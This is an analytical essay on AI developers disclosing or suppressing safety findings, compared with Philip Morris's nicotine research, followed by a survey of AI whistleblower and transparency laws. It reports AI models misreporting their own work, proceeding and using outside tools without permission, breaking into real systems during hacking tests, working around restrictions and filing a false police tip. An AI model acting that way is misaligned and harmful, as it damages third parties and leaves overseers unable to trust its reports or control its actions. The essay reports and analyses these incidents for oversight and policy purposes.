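The deleted messages are weak evidence for either side. People hiding a leak might set messages to disappear, but so might people whose work involves discussing security. The letter does not mention Signal. If the messages were innocent, deleting them destroyed evidence that could have cleared the researchers.

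*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information OpenAI was protecting concerned the architecture of its infrastructure. That sounds like a trade secret, unlike DeNoble's finding about rats and nicotine. A new model design can be valuable to competitors and also make the model harder to monitor, so a researcher who tells an outside expert about it may be both raising a safety concern and giving away a secret.

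The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to stop working with METR. But on November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other groups to assess its models from inside the company. One of the three was Apollo Research, where Balesni had been a founding member. Altman had promised in September to give evaluators the kind of access employees have, but Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the new scheme falls short of this.

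Twenty House Democrats suspected retaliation, and on October 29 they asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified firing them. They also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This is the clearest example of an unwelcome warning at OpenAI before the dismissals, but the lawmakers did not say that it came from any of the three researchers.

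### Telling suppression from reorganization

In April 1984 Philip Morris ended a line of research, stopped experiments midway and abolished DeNoble's job. OpenAI has done some of these things separately. It dissolved teams but kept many of their members, and after dissolving its Superalignment team it still employed people to study alignment, including Korbak and Balesni.

OpenAI has also reassigned a safety leader while keeping his team. In July 2024 it removed Aleksander Madry as head of Preparedness, which assesses catastrophic risks from its models, and gave him a job on AI reasoning, according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Such a move can weaken a team without disbanding it, or it can simply put a good scientist on a project the company considers more important.

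Different evidence would point to suppression in each case:

| Act | Possible ordinary reason | Evidence that would suggest suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolving a team | Its leaders left, or the company wanted the work done in other departments | The team had just reported an unwelcome result, and nobody was allowed to continue that work |
| Moving a person | The company needed the person's skills elsewhere | The successor had less authority to report risks or delay a release |
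| Dismissing a person | The person broke a rule that applied to everyone | Employees who broke the same rule for other reasons kept their jobs |

The evidence that OpenAI closed the three teams to suppress research is thin by this standard. Companies reorganize often, and no known document connects any of the closures with a result OpenAI wanted to hide. At Philip Morris, by contrast, the lawyer Sirridge advised in a letter against both doing and publishing the research.

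But a company can also avoid unwelcome results by denying a team resources, in which case there may never be a finding to hide. Superalignment's requests for computing power and OpenAI's replies would be useful evidence. If OpenAI refused requests of every kind, it probably wanted the processors for its products. If it approved routine work but refused experiments that might show its models were dangerous, its conduct would look much more like Philip Morris's.

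The most useful comparison for the dismissals is with other employees who broke the same rules. Suppose, as an invented example, that twenty people at OpenAI had discussed their work with outsiders in disappearing messages. OpenAI's explanation would be hard to believe if it fired three safety researchers and only warned seventeen people who had been chatting with investors and recruiters, but much more believable if it fired nearly all twenty. The House Democrats asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, but the answer would not show how it treated people who broke the same rules for unrelated reasons.

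Outsiders would also need to see the rules in force last summer and the dates of the alleged violations. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to send the three of them any specific concerns in writing, and predicted that it would not.

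## AI developers that published or acted on unwelcome safety findings

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled a new model because of what its own researchers found in testing, three days before the newspaper reported the dismissals at the company. Over much of the same summer and fall, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into or interfered with real computer systems. In November, it allowed METR to publish a finding that one of Anthropic's safety reports had been too reassuring. These cases differ from the pattern at Philip Morris, though each is weaker evidence of openness than it first appears.

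### OpenAI's cancelled model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company dropped the release over concerns its researchers had raised, and called this a rare step for a major developer.

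OpenAI shelved its newest AI model, confirming that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

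The Journal reported that researchers raised the concerns and the company made the decision, so it is hard to tell from outside whether Jain's team could have stopped the release by itself. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described reviews that a model must pass before staff can use it and before release, and said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

It is also hard to tell how strict the company's standard was. Suppose the previous model misreported its actions in 1 percent of test tasks. Zeff's phrase "higher levels of deception" would fit a rise to 1.2 percent or to 10 percent. Cancelling the release would suggest a very cautious company if the rate rose to 1.2 percent, but perhaps only a sensible one if it rose to 10 percent.

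The decision probably delayed OpenAI by only a month or so, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because an assistant that misreports its own work is a bad product. DeNoble's finding, by contrast, concerned the property that made cigarettes sell. OpenAI would face a harder test if it found a danger that customers didn't mind or even liked.

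OpenAI has also interrupted development, whereas Philip Morris stopped only its research. In August, after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Claude on other people's computers

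Developers test whether a model can hack by giving it a practice network and telling it to break in. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during such tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository, where programmers get other people's code.

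In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic faulted its models as well as the misconfiguration. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but this is a reassuring conclusion about its own product and does not cover a separate incident that UK government testers reported.

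On October 9 Anthropic also disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

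The best-documented delay among these cases followed a false tip about unsolved murders that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to a Philadelphia police website in July. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable." That figure doesn't separate the time the company took to notice the tip from the time it took to report it. Taking weeks to notice would show poor monitoring, and the company would be behaving like Philip Morris only if it noticed and then kept quiet.

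But the tip had ended up as spam, so the police were unlikely to discover on their own that an AI model had sent it. Anthropic could probably have kept this incident secret, so disclosing it is better evidence of openness than admitting something the victim already knew.

### What METR found at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed employee surveys, data on computing power and staffing, and the test scores of unreleased models. METR's staff did not try these models themselves and had not asked to, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, so the scores are Anthropic's own.

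Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

This was awkward for Anthropic because its public risk report in August had said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa compared this with the private version METR had read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

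Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the company had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones.

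The August sentence was accurate if the central estimate was right, but it was misleading because it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. The public learned this only because an outsider had read both versions.

### What readers can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information from METR's work, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

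Readers can still examine the benchmark trend and see how fragile the estimate is. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one big jump and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models make that argument much weaker, but nobody outside the company can rerun those tests.

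The other conclusions are harder to check. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted version, says Anthropic redacted the reasons for believing that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up. Mowshowitz says Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. Readers can therefore partly check how fast Anthropic is moving, but must trust METR on why it sped up and whether anything is likely to slow it down. METR conceded that readers were relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

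That judgment is fairly but not completely independent. METR discloses on its website that AI companies, including Anthropic, have given it access and credits for running their models. An evaluator that needs continued access has a reason to soften its criticism. But in May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic's February risk report, saying it did not adequately support its conclusion and relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. Anthropic still gave METR access to its internal data three months later.

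The terms of access matter as well. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had used the veto, the public might never have known that the review existed. The November terms were better in this respect because they let METR tell readers that something was missing.

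### Whether the reason for the redactions holds up

Faster rivals would be a commercial problem for Anthropic and, if AI is advancing dangerously fast, a safety problem for everyone. Anthropic would want to redact the same passages for either reason, so readers can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more.

A British parliamentary committee has since partly tested the stated reason. On November 27, its chair, Liam Byrne, asked for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, calling the material "highly commercially sensitive" and accepting that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The same day, Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development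 at Anthropic*).

A confidential copy would help rivals only if it leaked. That could happen, but the risk is much smaller than with publication, so Anthropic would find a second refusal harder to justify on the grounds it has given. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the company.

Even with the redactions, Anthropic let out a conclusion and kept back much of the evidence for it. Philip Morris kept back both.

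### The trouble with counting published findings

The unwelcome safety findings that AI developers have published show that some such findings get out, but not how many remain unpublished. Philip Morris's count of DeNoble's published papers likewise couldn't show how many of his findings went unpublished.

The number of damaging findings a company publishes about its models doesn't show how many it withheld. A company that published eight may have made ten or eighty. A low count is no easier to interpret. Careful testing finds more problems than careless testing, so the company with the most embarrassing record may be the safest.

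Outside testers could help estimate the total number of problems, much as biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch have marks. The testers' findings would serve as the second catch. Suppose the company had published eight problems and the testers independently found five. If the company had already published four of those five, it would seem to be publishing about 80 percent, which suggests a total of 8 / 0.8 = 10. If it had published only one of the five, the rate would be 20 percent and the total about 40.

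The estimate fails if the company publishes a finding because it knows outsiders have it too, or if outsiders mostly find the obvious problems, which the company is more likely to have found and published already. Outsiders also need to be able to test what they choose. Ruberry (2026) reported on September 9, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A developer may have a respectable reason for declining, but doing so leaves fewer outside findings to use in the estimate.

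METR's comparison of the two August reports is a more direct check, because its staff could see what Anthropic had left out. They found a modest bias toward reassurance. The finding covers only one section of one report, so it provides little basis for estimating what Anthropic or any other developer withholds elsewhere.

### Why AI developers have more reason to disclose

Some of the openness probably comes from circumstances Philip Morris never faced. The Richmond rats stayed in one building, but a model that breaks into another company's servers may leave traces that the owner can find and publicize. Meta and Google also confirmed in 2026 that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, which made such an admission less damaging for any one developer. No other tobacco company had made a similar admission in DeNoble's day.

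Some alarming findings can also help promote the company that publishes them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people could lose control of AI systems that design their successors, and reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The second point may interest investors more than the first. Philip Morris, by contrast, could hardly have promoted its cigarettes by saying that customers would find it hard to quit.

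Anthropic can also use evidence of danger politically. In the letter refusing Byrne's request, White called METR's findings serious and linked them to chief executive Dario Amodei's proposals for AI safety legislation. Philip Morris, by contrast, wanted to avoid regulation.

The law is also beginning to require more disclosure. In May OpenAI (2026) published a framework that sets out how its safety practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a letter of September 4, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), committee chair Chi Onwurah asked the British government what reporting requirements cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A company that expects such questions may prefer to disclose before a law requires it to.

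These incentives are strong for a break-in that a victim might notice, and for a result that makes a model look powerful. They are much weaker for, for example, an experiment showing that a company's method of monitoring its models doesn't work, if only a few employees know about it and no outsider has been harmed. Findings of that kind are the most likely to be missing from the public record, and the self-administration experiments in Richmond nearly were.

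## Legal protection for company researchers and their findings

Governments have begun to write whistleblower and transparency laws for AI developers, partly to reveal findings that only a few employees know about. DeNoble's case is a good test of these laws because Philip Morris's treatment of his research is documented in detail. Since none of the laws applies to cigarettes, the test is how they would apply to an AI developer that treated a laboratory the same way.

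A law can protect four different things:

- the researcher who reports a danger,
- the team that does the research,
- the data, and
- publication of the results.

Philip Morris made DeNoble withdraw his paper from publication in July 1983. It disbanded the team in April 1984, and the laboratory's data disappeared within about a week. In 1986 the company's lawyer threatened DeNoble and Mele for giving talks. In 1994 the two researchers needed to be free to answer questions from Congress.

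### Which dangers an employee can report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law forbids covered developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Staff can report such a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on it.

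The danger has to come from a "catastrophic risk," which SB 53 defines narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently fall short, and that hundreds of deaths at different times might not count as one incident.

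Smoking would fail this test, because cigarettes kill people one at a time. The nearest AI equivalent of DeNoble's finding might be evidence that a chatbot makes people dependent on it. Even if that harmed thousands of users, SB 53 would not protect an employee who reported only the danger. The employee would also have to identify a broken law, such as SB 53's own ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California protects any employee who reports a violation.

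The proposed federal law is broader. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect reports of violations of federal law and of a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026. They thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote.

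Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the phrase about failing to respond appropriately would make whistleblowers prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. Philip Morris could have cited its nicotine analogue program, which was a real attempt to make cigarettes safer.

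New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped whistleblower protections, while AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* lists them among its provisions. This disagreement matters less because New York's general labor law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that such a danger can include serious harm to one person.

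The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, which have included the AI Act since August 2026. It does not protect reports of a danger that breaks no rule, although it counts conduct that defeats a law's purpose as a breach. The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may be a breach. The directive takes effect through national laws, and it is unclear how much it would help a researcher employed in California.

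| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who can report | Effect on a confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees, but not contractors | A developer may not make or enforce one that blocks a protected report by safety staff |
| EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | In force | Current and former workers, contractors and others with a work connection | It does not bind someone making a protected report |
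| New York's general labor law, alongside the RAISE Act | Labor law in force; RAISE Act starts January 1, 2027 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | No express rule |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Current and former employees and contractors | It cannot waive the right to make a protected report |

### What happens if a company retaliates

Employees can rarely prove why a company fired them. SB 53 makes this easier. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the developer has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The federal bill would work similarly and would also give a successful whistleblower reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation.

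The fines are much weaker. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, which is 0.002 percent of revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large. The federal bill has no fines. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1 percent of worldwide revenue per violation, which would be $5 million for the same company.

These remedies would have been a poor fit for DeNoble even if he could have used them. A court can order a company to reinstate a researcher, but by the time DeNoble left, Philip Morris had abolished his job and emptied his laboratory. He wanted to publish his experiments, and back pay would not have allowed him to do so.

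### The withdrawn paper and the warning letters

None of these laws would have given DeNoble a right to publish in 1983 without his employer's consent. SB 53 does require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results, when they release a new model. A finding could therefore reach the public even if the researchers could not publish it themselves, but it would be in the company's words and probably without the methods other scientists would need to repeat the work.

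Companies confidentially send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements. This leaves a large gap in public disclosure, because developers now use their most capable models internally before anyone else gets them.

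The ban on misleading statements might do more to prevent selective publication. Philip Morris encouraged DeNoble to publish the experiments that found no withdrawal effect but stopped the paper on self-administration. A developer that summarized only its reassuring tests of a catastrophic risk could be breaking California law, and an employee could safely report it to the attorney general.

DeNoble and Mele had already left the company by the time of the 1986 letters, so a law would have had to cover former employees to protect them. SB 53 defines a covered person as an "employee" and does not mention former ones. The federal bill expressly covers former employees and would forbid a company to threaten them over a protected report. But both protect reports only to particular recipients, which do not include a scientific conference. Even under the federal bill, Taussig could have sent much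 the same letters about the two talks, though he could not have used the agreement to stop DeNoble from taking the same results to a government agency, provided they met the bill's definition of a danger.

The EU directive is the only one of these laws that explicitly protects going public. A whistleblower can usually do so after reporting to the authorities and getting no adequate action within a set period, normally three months. Someone who reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or obvious danger can go public at once. DeNoble would have had to report a breach of the law first, and asking Osdene for permission to publish, as he did in 1985, would not have counted as a report.

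The limits on who can receive a protected disclosure also matter for the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026. METR and Redwood Research are private organizations, so neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect an employee simply for talking to them about a danger. Gitau and colleagues add that the federal bill does not cover the evaluators' own staff, who may see a developer misreport its test results but do not work for that developer.

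A confidentiality agreement can also silence people even if no one enforces it. OpenAI's exit agreements seem to have done so, since Altman said the company never took back anyone's earned equity. SB 53 forbids developers from making contracts that prevent safety staff from reporting to the authorities. The federal bill would only make such terms unenforceable, so an employee who reads the contract but not the statute might still keep quiet. Gitau and colleagues therefore want Congress to prohibit agreements that discourage reporting, as US securities regulators already do.

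### Testifying to Congress

The federal bill would have helped DeNoble most in 1994, because it protects testimony and reports to members and committees of Congress. He would not have needed Philip Morris to release him from his agreement, which the company probably did that spring.

SB 53 is less clear because it does not define "federal authority," and LawAI warns that the term might not include members of Congress. An older California law protects employees who testify at a public body's hearing, but only if their testimony is about suspected violations of the law. DeNoble testified mainly about what nicotine did to rats and what his employer did with the results.

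### Whether any rule keeps a team open

None of these laws would have prevented Philip Morris from closing the laboratory. They restrict how a company treats a person who reports something, and a company that dissolves a whole department can usually give a business reason. If it closed the department to punish one member for a protected report, that person might win a claim, but the department would stay closed.

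SB 53 makes it slightly harder to close a safety team. Large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including their internal governance. If the framework assigns testing to a particular team, the company can't close the team and leave the tests undone without rewriting the framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can avoid this disclosure by describing the tests in its framework without naming who does them.

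The AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, regardless of who does the work. This protects the testing rather than the team, which may be enough for routine tests. Such a requirement would not have saved the DeNoble laboratory's acetaldehyde research, which began because DeNoble was curious about other molecules in smoke. A regulator listing required tests in 1981 would probably not have thought to include it.

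Lawmakers have given stronger protection to individual roles in other fields. European data protection law forbids an organization to dismiss its data protection officer for doing the job, and requires it to provide the resources the officer needs. EU banking rules forbid managers to remove a bank's head of risk without approval from the board members who supervise management. A similar rule for AI developers would make managers explain the closure of a team to people who had not ordered it. The rule would still allow closures, as it should, since some teams do poor work and others finish their work.

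If an AI company closed a safety team today, the team's data would be slightly safer than Philip Morris's was in 1984. Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted version for five years. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and show it to regulators on request. Neither rule would make a company finish an experiment it had stopped midway, and the results Philip Morris lost for good were probably those of unfinished experiments.

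### The White House commitments

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
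- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them; and
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

On December 3, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to set up an internal safety team and bring in an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

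The accord's commitments are voluntary and not legally binding, although Trump called the accord morally binding. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could form a team in December and dissolve it in March without breaking its promise to form one, though doing so would be hard to reconcile with the accord's purpose. The team's job is also limited to checking controls, so a company could keep the team while ending more open-ended research into what its models might do.

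The board committee is potentially the most useful part. DeNoble reported through Charles and Osdene to a vice president, and as far as anyone knows, executives in New York could close his laboratory without explaining the decision to an independent director. A committee that regularly heard from the internal team would at least notice when the reports stopped. But directors owe their duties to the company, and Philip Morris's directors might well have agreed that protecting a billion-dollar business mattered more than continuing the rat experiments. The auditors may not be fully independent either, because the companies hire them and they may want to be hired again.

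### Government evaluators inside companies

A government evaluator would not depend on the company for a job. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy that would place such evaluators inside AI developers. The bill would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and it would leave stronger state laws in place. Congress has not passed it, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

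If an evaluator had been working in Richmond in 1984, they could have read the 1983 annual report, watched the rats press levers, and told a regulator about the closure the same day. The company could still have closed the laboratory, but it could not have assumed that this would keep the results from the government, so it would have had less reason to close it.

How much this would help depends on what evaluators may see and whom they may tell. An evaluator who sees only finished models would miss a cancelled experiment, and one who has full access for years may come to share the company's outlook, a familiar problem with bank examiners. The regulator must also be able to act on the evaluator's report. LawAI finds it uncertain whether regulators could act on whistleblower reports under SB 53, because California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken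 no law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage research

A serious objection to making companies reveal what they find is that they may stop looking. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell agreed that disclosure helps customers once a company has the information. But they argued that a company has more reason to look for risks if it can keep bad news to itself, so society is sometimes better off leaving disclosure voluntary.

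Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety test costs $2 million and is equally likely to show that the product is safer or more dangerous than customers thought. Publishing the good result would add $10 million to profits, and publishing the bad one would subtract $10 million. A company that can hide bad results expects to gain $3 million from the test (0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3), so it runs the test. A company that must publish either result expects to lose $2 million (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 − 2 = −2), so it does not. The public then learns nothing, whereas under voluntary disclosure it would have had an even chance of learning that the product was safer than it thought.

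The example assumes that customers do not read silence as bad news. They would if they knew the company had run the test, and hiding the result would then gain it little. But usually they can't tell whether a silent company has a bad result or no result. Polinsky and Shavell found that if a company is liable for all the harm its product causes, even when it was careful, the two disclosure rules lead to the same outcome.

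The legal scholar Wendy Wagner argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that American law can reward manufacturers for not testing their products. People who get sick must usually prove that the product made them sick, and they can't if nobody has done the research. Often only the manufacturer could have done it cheaply.

Philip Morris had no general duty to publish its research, but discovery in smokers' lawsuits could force it to hand over internal reports, and Sirridge advised against even "performing" nicotine research for that reason. A law that simply required cigarette companies to publish their studies might have led Philip Morris to close the laboratory sooner, or never to open it.

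The usual reply is that a duty to disclose must be paired with a duty to test. Drug companies can't sell a product without trials, so they run them even though they are expensive and the results may ruin the product. Wagner proposed a similar rule for the courts, under which a manufacturer that had not done basic safety testing would have to prove that its product did not cause the plaintiff's harm. In the invented example, a company that must test or pay a penalty will test if the penalty exceeds $2 million.

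By that measure SB 53 is too weak, since its maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It also lets each developer design the tests. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer would find it much harder to treat the fine as a cheaper alternative to testing.

When tests are required, a company can choose or design ones it expects to pass, and the tests cover only dangers that somebody has already thought of. Reporting findings confidentially to a regulator may discourage voluntary research less than publishing them would, because customers and competitors do not see the reports. The company would still have to trust the regulator not to use every report against it.

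The objection is weaker for tests that developers need anyway to sell a good product, such as tests of whether a model ignores instructions. A disclosure rule is most likely to discourage research with little commercial value, such as studies of whether users are becoming dependent on a chatbot they like.

### Legitimate reasons for secrecy

Some findings should stay secret, at least for a while. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, publishing the successful prompts would give readers the same help. A detailed account of how a monitoring system fails could help people, and perhaps future models, evade it. Companies also need time to fix security flaws before attackers learn of them, and it is fair for them to protect inventions that competitors could copy.

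SB 53 allows developers to redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It does not list embarrassment or the risk of a lawsuit as grounds for redaction. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Philip Morris might have justified withholding the recipe for 2'-methylnicotine as a trade secret, but it would have struggled to make the same case for the finding that rats press a lever to get ordinary nicotine.

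Most of these concerns justify limiting who receives a finding, not keeping it inside the company. A regulator with secure facilities can read the dangerous details while the public gets the conclusion. California's law works partly this way, since it exempts employee reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests. But "trade secret" is a broad term, and readers can't check the reason given for a redaction, as with METR's report on Anthropic. The company must keep the unredacted original for at least five years, so a court or the attorney general could check it.
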